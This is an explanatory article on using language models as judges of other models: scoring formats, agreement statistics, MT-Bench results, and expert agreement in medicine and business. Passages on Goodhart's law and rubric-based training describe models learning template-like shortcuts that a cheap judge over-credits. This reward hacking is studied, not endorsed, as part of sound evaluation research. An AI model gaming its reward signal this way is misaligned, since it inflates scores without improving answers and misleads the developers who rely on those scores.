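# Language models as judges of other models: their biases and whether they can serve as a reference

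## How model judges work and what a reference evaluator must do

A model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or labels the output of a language model. Its prompt contains a question, one or more answers and instructions for grading. The judge returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is everything else in the prompt (criteria, reference answers, examples) and ŷ is the verdict. An ordinary judge has only x, C and what it retains from training, so it cannot run the code it grades or look up the dosage in a medical answer. A newer kind, the agentic judge, uses tools to gather such evidence before it gives a verdict.

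Developers and researchers use strong models to grade weaker ones and to check other automatic graders. A judge that checks other graders serves as a reference evaluator, which means people treat its verdicts as correct when they check a weaker evaluator. People disagree about whether a model can fill that role or is only another proxy, an easier measure used in place of what they want to know.

### One example in three formats

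Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator. Answer A is two sentences long and correctly explains that bread goes stale because starch in the crumb recrystallises as it cools, which happens fastest a little above freezing. Answer B is five times as long, with a heading and bullet points. It wrongly blames the refrigerator's dry air, mentions "changes in the crumb" without saying what they are, and recommends the freezer.

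In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question with two answers and returns A, B or a tie. In single-answer grading, it gets one answer at a time and returns a number, such as 7 out of 10, which can be too high if the judge gives layout too much weight. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described both formats and their drawbacks in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models (twenty models make 190 pairs), while single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift with a different judge. They also tried putting a reference solution in the prompt, which suits questions that have one, such as mathematics problems.

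A rubric breaks the verdict into parts. Its author lists criteria for this particular question and gives each a weight w, and the judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0). The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the bread rubric gives 5 points for naming the change in the starch, 3 for sound storage advice and 2 for clear organisation. A careful judge gives A 7 out of 10 and B 5, but a careless one that accepts "changes in the crumb" as a mention of starch gives B all 10. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 53,447 cases in which a judge had credited a criterion and three stronger judges had all rejected it. In about a third of them, the judge had made this kind of error, counting something the answer never stated.

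### Why judges came into use, and for what

Before 2023, people graded open-ended text mainly by reading it or by using a program to count the words it shared with a reference answer, as the metrics BLEU and ROUGE do for translation and summarisation. Human grading is slow and expensive, and graders often disagree. Word counting is cheap and repeatable, but it gives a low score to a correct answer whose wording differs from the reference. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a substitute for human raters to compare chat assistants on questions with no fixed answer.

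You et al. list three uses of model judges that have since become routine: comparing models on benchmarks, supplying the reward signal in training, and filtering synthetic data. How common each use is varies by field. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 37 of 49 healthcare studies used the judge solely for evaluation and only 3 used it to train a model.

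A judge's price matters most in training, because reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer at every step. The model being trained writes several answers to a question, the judge scores each one, and the procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore usually relies on a cheap judge for the rewards and a better one for occasional checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) paid $0.15 per million input tokens (word fragments) for the small judge that supplied the rewards, and $3 for the stronger judge that graded the same model every 20 steps.

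### Goodhart's law as a gap between two evaluators

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, describes the problem with optimizing for a cheap evaluator's scores. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* quotes it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper applies the law to reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer and then use as a proxy for those people. The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The winner may score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. With four samples it is usually a decent answer, but with many thousands the search has far more chances to find an answer that scores well mainly because the reward model is wrong about it.

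Goodhart's law provides no way to detect when a proxy has failed, and OpenAI's mathematics assumes access to the true objective, which developers seldom have. In practice, researchers therefore consider a proxy to have failed when a weaker evaluator's score keeps rising and a stronger evaluator's score does not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of humans as the stronger evaluator, and recent work uses frontier models, the strongest available.

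The definition needs an evaluator at the upper end because a small reward model's score can't show on its own whether training has improved the answers. Suppose the average score for a model in training climbs from 0.5 to 0.9. The answers may have become much better, they may have improved for a while and then stopped, or they may have gained headings and bullet points while the explanations stayed as wrong as answer B. The score rises the same way in every case because training is designed to raise it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes this point about its own training rubric, whose score was bound to rise and was uninformative on its own. A second small reward model trained on the same data would be little help, since its score would probably rise too.

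Now let a frontier judge grade the same answers, and say its average goes from 0.5 up to 0.6 and back to 0.55. That looks like a failure of the reward model, and it probably is one. But the inference has a gap in it, which a little algebra exposes. Write q for the true average quality of the answers at some point in training. Each evaluator's average score is then q + b, where b is its judge bias: its average score for a model minus that model's true average. Subtract one evaluator from the other:

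(q + b_weak) − (q + b_strong) = b_weak − b_strong

True quality cancels out of the gap between the two scores, so the gap's growth from 0 to 0.35 in the example shows only that the difference between the two biases grew by 0.35. Attributing all of that growth to the reward model requires assuming that the frontier judge's bias did not change.

Yang and colleagues partly defend that belief. They correctly argue that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve by a constant, which cannot make the curve fall while the other rises. They concede that the test cannot rule out a strong judge whose errors change as the model changes. For example, a judge that marks down bulleted answers would show a decline as the model started using bullets, even if the quality of the content stayed the same. They also examined which criteria the cheap judge over-credited and how the model's answers changed,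 and found evidence of template-like shortcuts in both.

### Four questions for a candidate

Placing an evaluator at the upper end therefore requires justification. The four questions below are a working list and don't come from any single study.

1. Is it more accurate than the evaluator it checks?
2. Are its errors free of a consistent direction?
3. Do its errors differ from those of the evaluator it checks?
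4. Does it hold up when something is optimized against it?

Studies measure a judge's accuracy against ground-truth labels, the verdicts that the researchers have decided to treat as correct. A label may come from an expert, an answer key or a program that checks the answer. Soboroff (2024) writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a comparison with an answer key is a measurement "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe."

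The simplest figure is the agreement rate: the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict as the human or the ground-truth label. It flatters lazy judges. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge that marks everything right scores 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains the numerator as the agreement beyond chance and the denominator as the agreement beyond chance that perfectly agreeing raters would have reached. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. For the lazy judge pₑ is also 0.8, so kappa is 0. If half the answers in a set are right and half are wrong, a judge that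 calls half the set right and reaches the same 80% agreement has a kappa of 0.6.

Kappa and the agreement rate can differ widely in practice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that kappa was lower than the agreement rate for all of them, by 34 to 41 percentage points on one benchmark. Some of the gap may arise because their agreement rate leaves out the items that humans called a tie.

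Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly all the items have the same label. Suppose two raters each label 95 of 100 pairs equivalent and 5 different, with no overlap between their sets of 5. They agree on 90% of the pairs, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It is arguable whether the low kappa is paradoxical or fair, since the raters never agreed that a pair was different.

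An accurate judge can still be biased in one direction. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the social sciences between random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and systematic error, which shifts them together. Averaging reduces only random error. If a judge's errors are independent and typically about one point per answer, its average over 10,000 answers will be off by about a hundredth of a point, but if it always scores one point too high, the average will also be one point too high. Running the judge twice doesn't solve this problem either, because, as Norman and colleagues note, a judge that always picks the first answer would agree with itself perfectly.

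Judges' errors usually seem to lean in one direction. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026), models rated how well passages of text met a searcher's need, and they consistently overrated unsuitable passages, often with high confidence. *The RAT* (2026) also found that a small judge of question-answering systems passed so many bad answers that it overstated the systems' success rates. Such a bias harms a ranking mainly when it differs between the models being ranked, as when a judge is generous to long answers and one of the models writes long answers.

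Errors that the checker shares with the evaluator under check are harder to see. If the reward model and the frontier judge both accept "changes in the crumb" as a mention of starch, both curves rise, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gives a small example from human rights law. Three model judges scored the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning, and their agreement with each other was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows more than two raters. Three human annotators reached 0.09. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the judges were consistent with a shared model pattern and not with human judgment. That reading is plausible, but the human average is a poor reference because the three annotators agreed so little.

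A similar problem arises when models check the test items themselves. Linguists build benchmarks from pairs of sentences, one meant to be grammatical and one not, and people check that the labels are right. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines what happens when a model does this instead. A model that agrees with the intended labels more often than people do will look like the better checker if judged by its agreement rate, but it will miss the items whose labels people would reject, which are the ones the check is meant to find.

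Researchers often choose judges from different developers so that the judges will make different errors. The expert-guided rubric study re-scored its answers with two judges from outside the training judge's family, one of them Mistral-7B, a small model by 2026 standards. Both judges differed from the training judge and had the correct answer in the prompt, but it is less clear whether they were accurate.

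Optimizing against a frontier judge is also subject to Goodhart's law. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the judge as a proxy, prone to drift toward rewarding fluent form over the actual outcome. The common precaution is to keep the strong judge out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models from different developers for evaluation only, and called it "a stronger reference, not ground truth". This precaution is weaker if developers then pick the model version that the strong judge scores highest, because that is best-of-n sampling with a small n.

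### Good enough, or only another proxy

Zheng and colleagues argue that a strong judge can stand in for people, because GPT-4 in their MT-Bench study matched human preferences about as often as people matched each other. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) are more cautious and, in *AltRA-Test*, make replacement depend on a test. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human verdicts on each and replaces one of them with the model's. It supports replacing a human annotator only if agreement within the mixed panel is statistically no worse than within the all-human one.

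Soboroff, a search evaluation researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, holds that a model judge is only another proxy, because whatever supplies the answer key limits what anyone can measure. If the judge wrongly attributes stale bread to dry air, it marks down answer A, which is correct. Soboroff accepts that human answer keys impose the same limit, and Chehbouni and colleagues point to vague instructions and shifting definitions in the human ratings that researchers use to validate judges. Soboroff does allow that a model may give a useful measurement if it knows more than the systems it grades, for example because it has human verdicts on the same test questions. By the same reasoning, a physician's rubric or the worked solution to a mathematics problem could give a judge the same advantage.

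## How often judges agree with human preferences

### The 2023 result

The practice of checking model judges against human votes largely began with MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided evenly among eight categories such as writing, coding and the humanities. For example, a model must write a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training. GPT-4 and 58 people then compared the answers in pairs, with the people casting about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call these raters experts because most were graduate students, but the raters got their questions at random, so some may well have judged answers outside their field.

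GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. These are the agreement rates for the opening questions, without the follow-ups:

| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater | 85% | 66% |
| Two raters | 81% | 63% |
| Two judges choosing at random | 50% | 33% |

The figures people usually quote are 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters and 81% agreement among the raters themselves. Both leave out every comparison that either side called a tie, which removes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a rater. The excluded comparisons include those where GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers was swapped. With ties counted, GPT-4 still agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but both rates are nearly 20 percentage points lower.

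Leaving out ties also makes the difference between judges look smaller. In a second comparison, Zheng and colleagues checked the models' judgments against votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time and GPT-3.5, a weaker model, 83%. With ties included, the rates were 64% and 54%.

Agreement also depends on which models are being compared. GPT-4 agreed with the raters about 70% of the time when two models were similar in strength, and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. A set that includes both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B has many pairs that are easy to judge. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model can expect agreement closer to 70%.

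A judge that usually sides with the majority can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. If 75% of people prefer answer A, two people picked at random agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a judge that picks A agrees with 75% of them. So GPT-4's 85% agreement with the raters, compared with 81% among the raters themselves, doesn't mean that it judged better than they did.

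When raters had disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, the researchers also showed them its reasoning. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4's judgments can help people judge better. That's possible, but people can also abandon a correct verdict after reading a fluent argument against it, so the 34% is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right.

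The result became the usual justification for using model judges because it replaced the vague question of whether a judge is any good with a comparison that anyone could understand. If a model disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other, using it in their place seems to do no harm. The study's questions and votes were also public, so developers could check the next judge in the same way.

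### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues ran that check in March and April 2026 on 21 judges from nine providers, from the small Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 items from JudgeBench, where the label marks the objectively correct answer, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. They also repeated judgments to test consistency and swapped the order of answers to test bias, which brought the total to about 541,000 judgments. They turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, so some judges might do better with it on.

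On MT-Bench, agreement rates ranged from 78.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.376 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4 had already reached about 85% agreement in 2023, though the two studies are not strictly comparable because Zheng and colleagues left out the judge's ties as well as the raters'. Still, about 85% looks like a ceiling, probably because the raters agree with each other only 81% of the time, which limits how often a judge can agree with them.

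### Where the gap between agreement and kappa comes from

Norman and colleagues attribute the wide gap between the agreement rate and kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement. They argue that because the benchmark has three balanced labels (A, B and tie), two raters would agree a third of the time by luck, so an agreement rate of 80 to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the gap that chance can produce:

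pₒ − κ = pₑ(1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

With pₑ at one third, the right-hand side is half the rate of disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the human label on 15.1% of items, so correcting for chance should subtract about 7.5 points from its agreement rate and give a kappa of 0.77. Its kappa was 0.511. The correction would give a kappa that low only if pₑ were 0.69, which is impossible with balanced labels. If two raters use the labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is lowest when the labels are balanced.

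The rest of the gap almost certainly comes from the human ties that the agreement rate leaves out. The kappa seems to cover all items, since Norman and colleagues describe the labels behind it as A, B and tie. If pₑ is one third, a kappa of 0.511 means that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label on about 67% of all items. Counting ties lowers its score from 0.85 to 0.67, and correcting for chance lowers it to 0.51, so each accounts for roughly half the gap. The split changes a little if the labels aren't perfectly balanced.

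Two other results fit this account. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with raters 66% of the time when ties counted. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is only about 6 points, and chance alone predicts 4.

The 85% agreement is therefore not mostly luck. The judges are good at picking the winner when a person prefers one answer, but they often fail to recognise pairs that a person finds equal. If a third of the items are ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict on only about a third of those ties. This weakness matters when two models are close.

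A kappa around 0.5 is less alarming when compared with the human raters' own. If chance agreement is one third, the 63% agreement between two people in 2023 gives a kappa of about 0.45, and some of the 21 judges score above that and some below. Norman and colleagues are right that developers should report kappa next to the agreement rate, provided both cover the same items.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

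Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. (Norman and colleagues also count Claude Opus 4.6, but their own table puts it fourth on RewardBench.)

Some of this movement is probably noise. On MT-Bench, the judges in fifth and seventeenth place differ by only 0.035 in kappa. The study reports no confidence intervals. A rough calculation for 2,391 comparisons gives each kappa a margin of error of about ±0.03. Comparing judges on the same items removes part of that error, but the order in the middle of the table is still weak evidence of which judges agree more with humans.

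Llama's drop in kappa, from 0.465 to 0.283 on JudgeBench, is too large to explain that way, and most of the other judges improved on that benchmark. Matching people's preferences and recognising correct answers appear to be partly different abilities, so a developer who picks a judge by its MT-Bench score has tested only how well it matches preferences.

### Tests for replacing a human annotator

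How much agreement is enough? Neither kappa nor the agreement rate comes with a threshold. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. It works like this:

1. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
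3. The researcher computes ρ_model, the share of items on which the model matched the others at least as well as that person did, and ρ_person, the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Items on which they did equally well count towards both.
4. A t-test checks whether ρ_model is greater than ρ_person − ε. The discount ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
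5. The researcher repeats this for every person, corrects for having run several tests, and computes the winning rate ω, the share of people against whom the model won. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose three people label 100 items and, compared with each person, the model does better on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Then ρ_model is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85, so the model is slightly worse than each person. It still wins against all three and passes if ε is 0.2, but it wins against none if ε is 0.1.

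Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the discount. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. A model also gets its largest discount against experts, which is slightly odd. The reasoning is that experts cost more and are more reliable. That is fair as a budget decision, but it means a model can pass while further behind experts than it could be behind other annotators.

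Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On the tenth, MT-Bench, all six had a winning rate of zero in the main experiment, including GPT-4o, which matched the majority vote 68% of the time.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the raters, because a good judge could easily fail with so little data. The dataset had 120 comparisons, three experts and only about two votes per comparison, so setting one expert aside often left a single vote to compare with. Still, GPT-4o failed a formal test on the benchmark that had been used to justify models as judges.

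A model can also pass for a poor reason. In SummEval, a set of rated summaries, human raters gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B passed on consistency, scoring far higher than the other models, because it also gave mostly top marks. The stronger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time.

Omar and colleagues, including all three creators of the original test, designed a newer version for data in which different people label different items. A model can pass only if disagreement rises by no more than 10% when it takes one person's place. The team tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models that reasoned step by step before answering passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

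One image dataset included ground-truth labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that passing tracks accuracy, at least where the people are reliable, as they were here, with 94% of their answers correct.

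Preferences are a harder case because people often disagree about them. In most of the datasets where people chose between generated outputs, human agreement was below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha. Such low agreement makes the test easier for a model to pass. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

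Passing therefore shows only how a model compares with one particular panel, and the test is easy to pass if that panel is careless or the task gives its members little to agree on.

### When both verdicts are reasonable

Some disagreement between judges and people arises because rating forms usually force a single choice, even when a rater finds more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem. If 70% of raters call a comment toxic, perhaps 70% are sure that it is and 30% are sure that it isn't, or perhaps 40% are sure that it is and the other 60% could accept either answer and split evenly. A judge that resolves doubtful cases differently from people will look inaccurate even if it finds the same answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer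 they could accept. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings.

In their most striking example, a toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge by the fuller ratings and second worst by forced choice. This result needs some caution because the original raters had given only forced choices, so the researchers had to estimate which other answers they would have accepted. In a five-judge version of the analysis, Mistral Small came out ahead of Claude Sonnet 3.5 when at least 30% of the raters who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" were assumed to accept "toxic" too. At 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stayed ahead. The general point still holds, and it also applies to MT-Bench, where a tie could mean that two answers are equally good or that each is better on a different reading of the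 question.

### Where the raters are wrong

All of these methods measure how well a judge matches the raters' verdicts. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for items with a fixed set of labels, a judge that always gives the majority vote gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing judges. If most raters prefer a long, tidy answer that wrongly blames stale bread on dry air, a judge that also rewards layout will agree with them, and a judge that picks the short, correct answer will lose points.

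Omar and colleagues simulated a bias that people and the model share. Their test still rejected models that made more random errors than the people did, but they acknowledge that a shared bias limits every test that relies on human annotations. They also simulated a pool of annotators in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. High agreement with human annotators can therefore reflect agreement with the largest group among them.

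Zheng and colleagues found early evidence that preference scores can differ widely from measures of knowledge. They trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Part of the MT-Bench gain is real, because an assistant that follows instructions is more useful than one that rambles. But another model in the same comparison, Alpaca-13B, scored 48.1 on MMLU and only 4.53 on MT-Bench, so the judge's scores ranked the less knowledgeable model higher.

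## How well judges match experts in specialist fields

MT-Bench's raters judged general chat. For medicine, finance or machine-learning research, a developer can have qualified professionals rate the answers instead. Their ratings set a higher standard, but professionals disagree too, so a judge's agreement with them is again compared with how often they agree with each other.

### Physicians

Much of the medical evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 with physicians' grading criteria. A judge reads a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. To check the judge, 186 physicians gave 60,896 such verdicts, using 34 general criteria.

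Studies of this kind usually report macro-F1 instead of the agreement rate. For the verdict "met", the formula is:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of items that the judge and the physician both call "met", b the number that only the judge calls "met", and c the number that only the physician does. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for "not met". Like kappa, it is low for a judge that gives the same answer whatever the item. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with the HealthBench physicians 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

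*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the physicians' verdicts, and *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer open model against those verdicts. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations to Japanese practice and had two physicians grade a reply to each. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced new cases, some based on real laboratory reports, and compared its grader with three physicians.

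| Benchmark | Judge | Judge's macro-F1 | Physicians' macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's grader) | 0.71 | 0.57–0.73, depending on the theme |
| HealthBench | Gemma-4-31B | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| JHealthBench-L | five current models in nine settings | 0.80–0.85 | 0.76 |
| Zhao and colleagues' benchmark | the benchmark's own grader | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The judges are within the physicians' range or above it in every row, but some of these comparisons flatter them.

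The physicians disagree in 22.5% of cases, which limits what any judge can score. Borgohain and Mariathas think this mostly explains GPT-4.1's 0.71, but the limit is higher than that. Nearly all cases have two physicians, and when they split, a judge matches exactly one of them whatever it answers. Given the proportions in the data, a judge that got every undisputed case right would score at least 0.80. To score 0.71, GPT-4.1 must have contradicted both physicians on about one undisputed case in eight, assuming it erred equally often in each direction. By the same arithmetic, a single physician would score about 0.68. GPT-4.1 therefore graded about as well as another physician would have, but it made many errors that the physicians' disagreement doesn't explain.

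Judges sometimes agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. On 52 conversations that also appear in HealthBench's physician data, Hisada and colleagues found that judges working in English scored about 0.67 for agreement with physicians, while the physicians scored 0.73 with each other. The sample is small, with 852 physician verdicts.

In the Japanese study, all nine settings scored above the physicians' 0.76, which measures how well the physicians agreed with each other. The judges' scores instead measure agreement with a final set of labels, for which a panel had settled the physicians' disagreements, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Against those labels, the two physicians score 0.86 and 0.90, better than any judge, but this comparison is unfair to the judges because the labels include the physicians' own verdicts.

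A rough estimate avoids both problems. The best judge matches the final labels on about 85% of items, and a physician matches them on about 88%. If their errors are unrelated, the judge and a physician agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 ≈ 0.77

The two physicians agreed with each other on 76% of items, so the best judges probably matched a single physician rather than beating one by nine points.

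A model that writes worse answers can still be the better grader. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a single graphics card, reached 0.85, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1-Sol came last at 0.80, although its answers to the medical questions were better than Qwen3.8-27B's, even when Qwen3.8-27B graded them. In all nine settings, the models also graded more harshly than the physicians. On a scale where a perfect reply scores 1, Qwen3.8-27B's scores were 0.05 too low on average and GPT-6.1-Sol's were 0.22 too low.

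Zhao and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They checked their grader against the majority of three physicians, and each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician settling the cases where those two disagreed. The grader scored slightly higher than the physicians, 0.93 against 0.90. All 1,296 verdicts were on replies by one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the grader might do worse on answers written in a different style.

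### Professional and research work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected real tasks from 44 occupations, including legal, nursing and engineering work. Professionals in each field compared a model's work with a human's without knowing which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI built an automated grader based on GPT-5. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work wins, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 if the human's work wins, and the agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. By this measure, agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and professionals, and 70.8% between professionals.

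The five-point gap is larger than it looks because guessing already scores well on this measure. Two raters answering at random would reach 50% if they never called a tie, and about 56% if they used all three verdicts equally often. The grader's score is therefore only two thirds to three quarters as far above chance as the professionals' score. The grader did worse when judging work from strong OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured work resembling its own. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, because some needed internet access and others a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as the main graders.

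In *PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), models try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a rubric, often with hundreds of criteria, which the researchers wrote with one of that paper's authors. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83 against human experts' grades on five partial replications, and o1 reached 0.84 at about twelve times the price. These figures are hard to interpret because Starace and colleagues treat the experts' grades as perfect and don't report how well experts agree with each other. The judge would be nearly as good as an expert if two experts agreed at 0.85, but well short of one if they agreed at 0.95.

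In *EuroExec*, by Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), the judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, did better than the experts. For this benchmark, 47 business experts wrote 413 tasks about European executive decisions, such as a personnel decision in Germany that has to go through the works council. Six models answered each task, and two experts graded each answer, which took more than 4,000 hours. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, went through a task-specific checklist, and ranked the six answers. The judge then graded the answers in the same way.

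Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the direct rankings, tau was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between the judge and an expert. This means that two experts ordered about two thirds of the pairs the same way, while the judge and an expert agreed on nearly three quarters.

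The judge gave stronger models higher scores than the experts did and weaker models lower ones. Arnal and colleagues think this wider spread inflated the correlation and so produced the judge's lead. That can't explain the lead in the direct rankings, because tau depends only on the order of the answers. More likely, the judge was close to the experts' consensus and individual experts differed from it, as may have happened with GPT-4 and MT-Bench's raters. The published figures also don't rule out that the judge got a high tau by putting the six models in their usual order every time, without assessing the particular answers.

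### Checking judges without experts

Because expert grading takes so long, some developers first compare judges with each other. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five judges score the feedback of a model that coaches dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, the two judges that can run on a school's own computers agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other.

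The exercise caught practical faults, such as replies that broke off early and one judge's reports of invented facts that no other judge supported. But no dental hygiene expert graded any of the feedback, and Claude Sonnet 5 had written both the training examples and the reference answers, so the exercise can't show that the judges recognise good advice. DeShong and colleagues accept this and propose, as a final step, comparing the judges with experts and the experts with each other. That step matters because the judges in the human rights study agreed mainly with each other.

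### What an expert's rubric does

The EuroExec experts agreed with each other more when they had a checklist. Their scores for the five general qualities had a correlation of only 0.29, but their checklist scores for the same answers had a correlation of 0.52. This is because two experienced managers may disagree about what matters when judging whether an answer's reasoning is sound, but they can mostly tell whether it advises the company to consult the works council just by reading it.

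Good rubrics break a judgement into small criteria that are easy to check. Starace and colleagues split each criterion until an expert could check each part in under 15 minutes. Zhao and colleagues allowed one behaviour per criterion and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar source. This probably helps to explain why agreement between their grader and physicians reached 0.90 or more, compared with around 0.70 on HealthBench's general criteria. The cases also differed, however. Rewording general criteria may achieve less. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which of the 34 criteria was being applied explained at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The rest depended mostly on the particular case.

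Grading with a rubric still depends on expert judgment, because the rubric's author has already decided what a good answer contains and how much each part is worth. The judge only has to find those parts in the text. High agreement with experts on rubric verdicts is therefore good evidence that a model can apply an expert's standard, but weak evidence that it could have set the standard itself.

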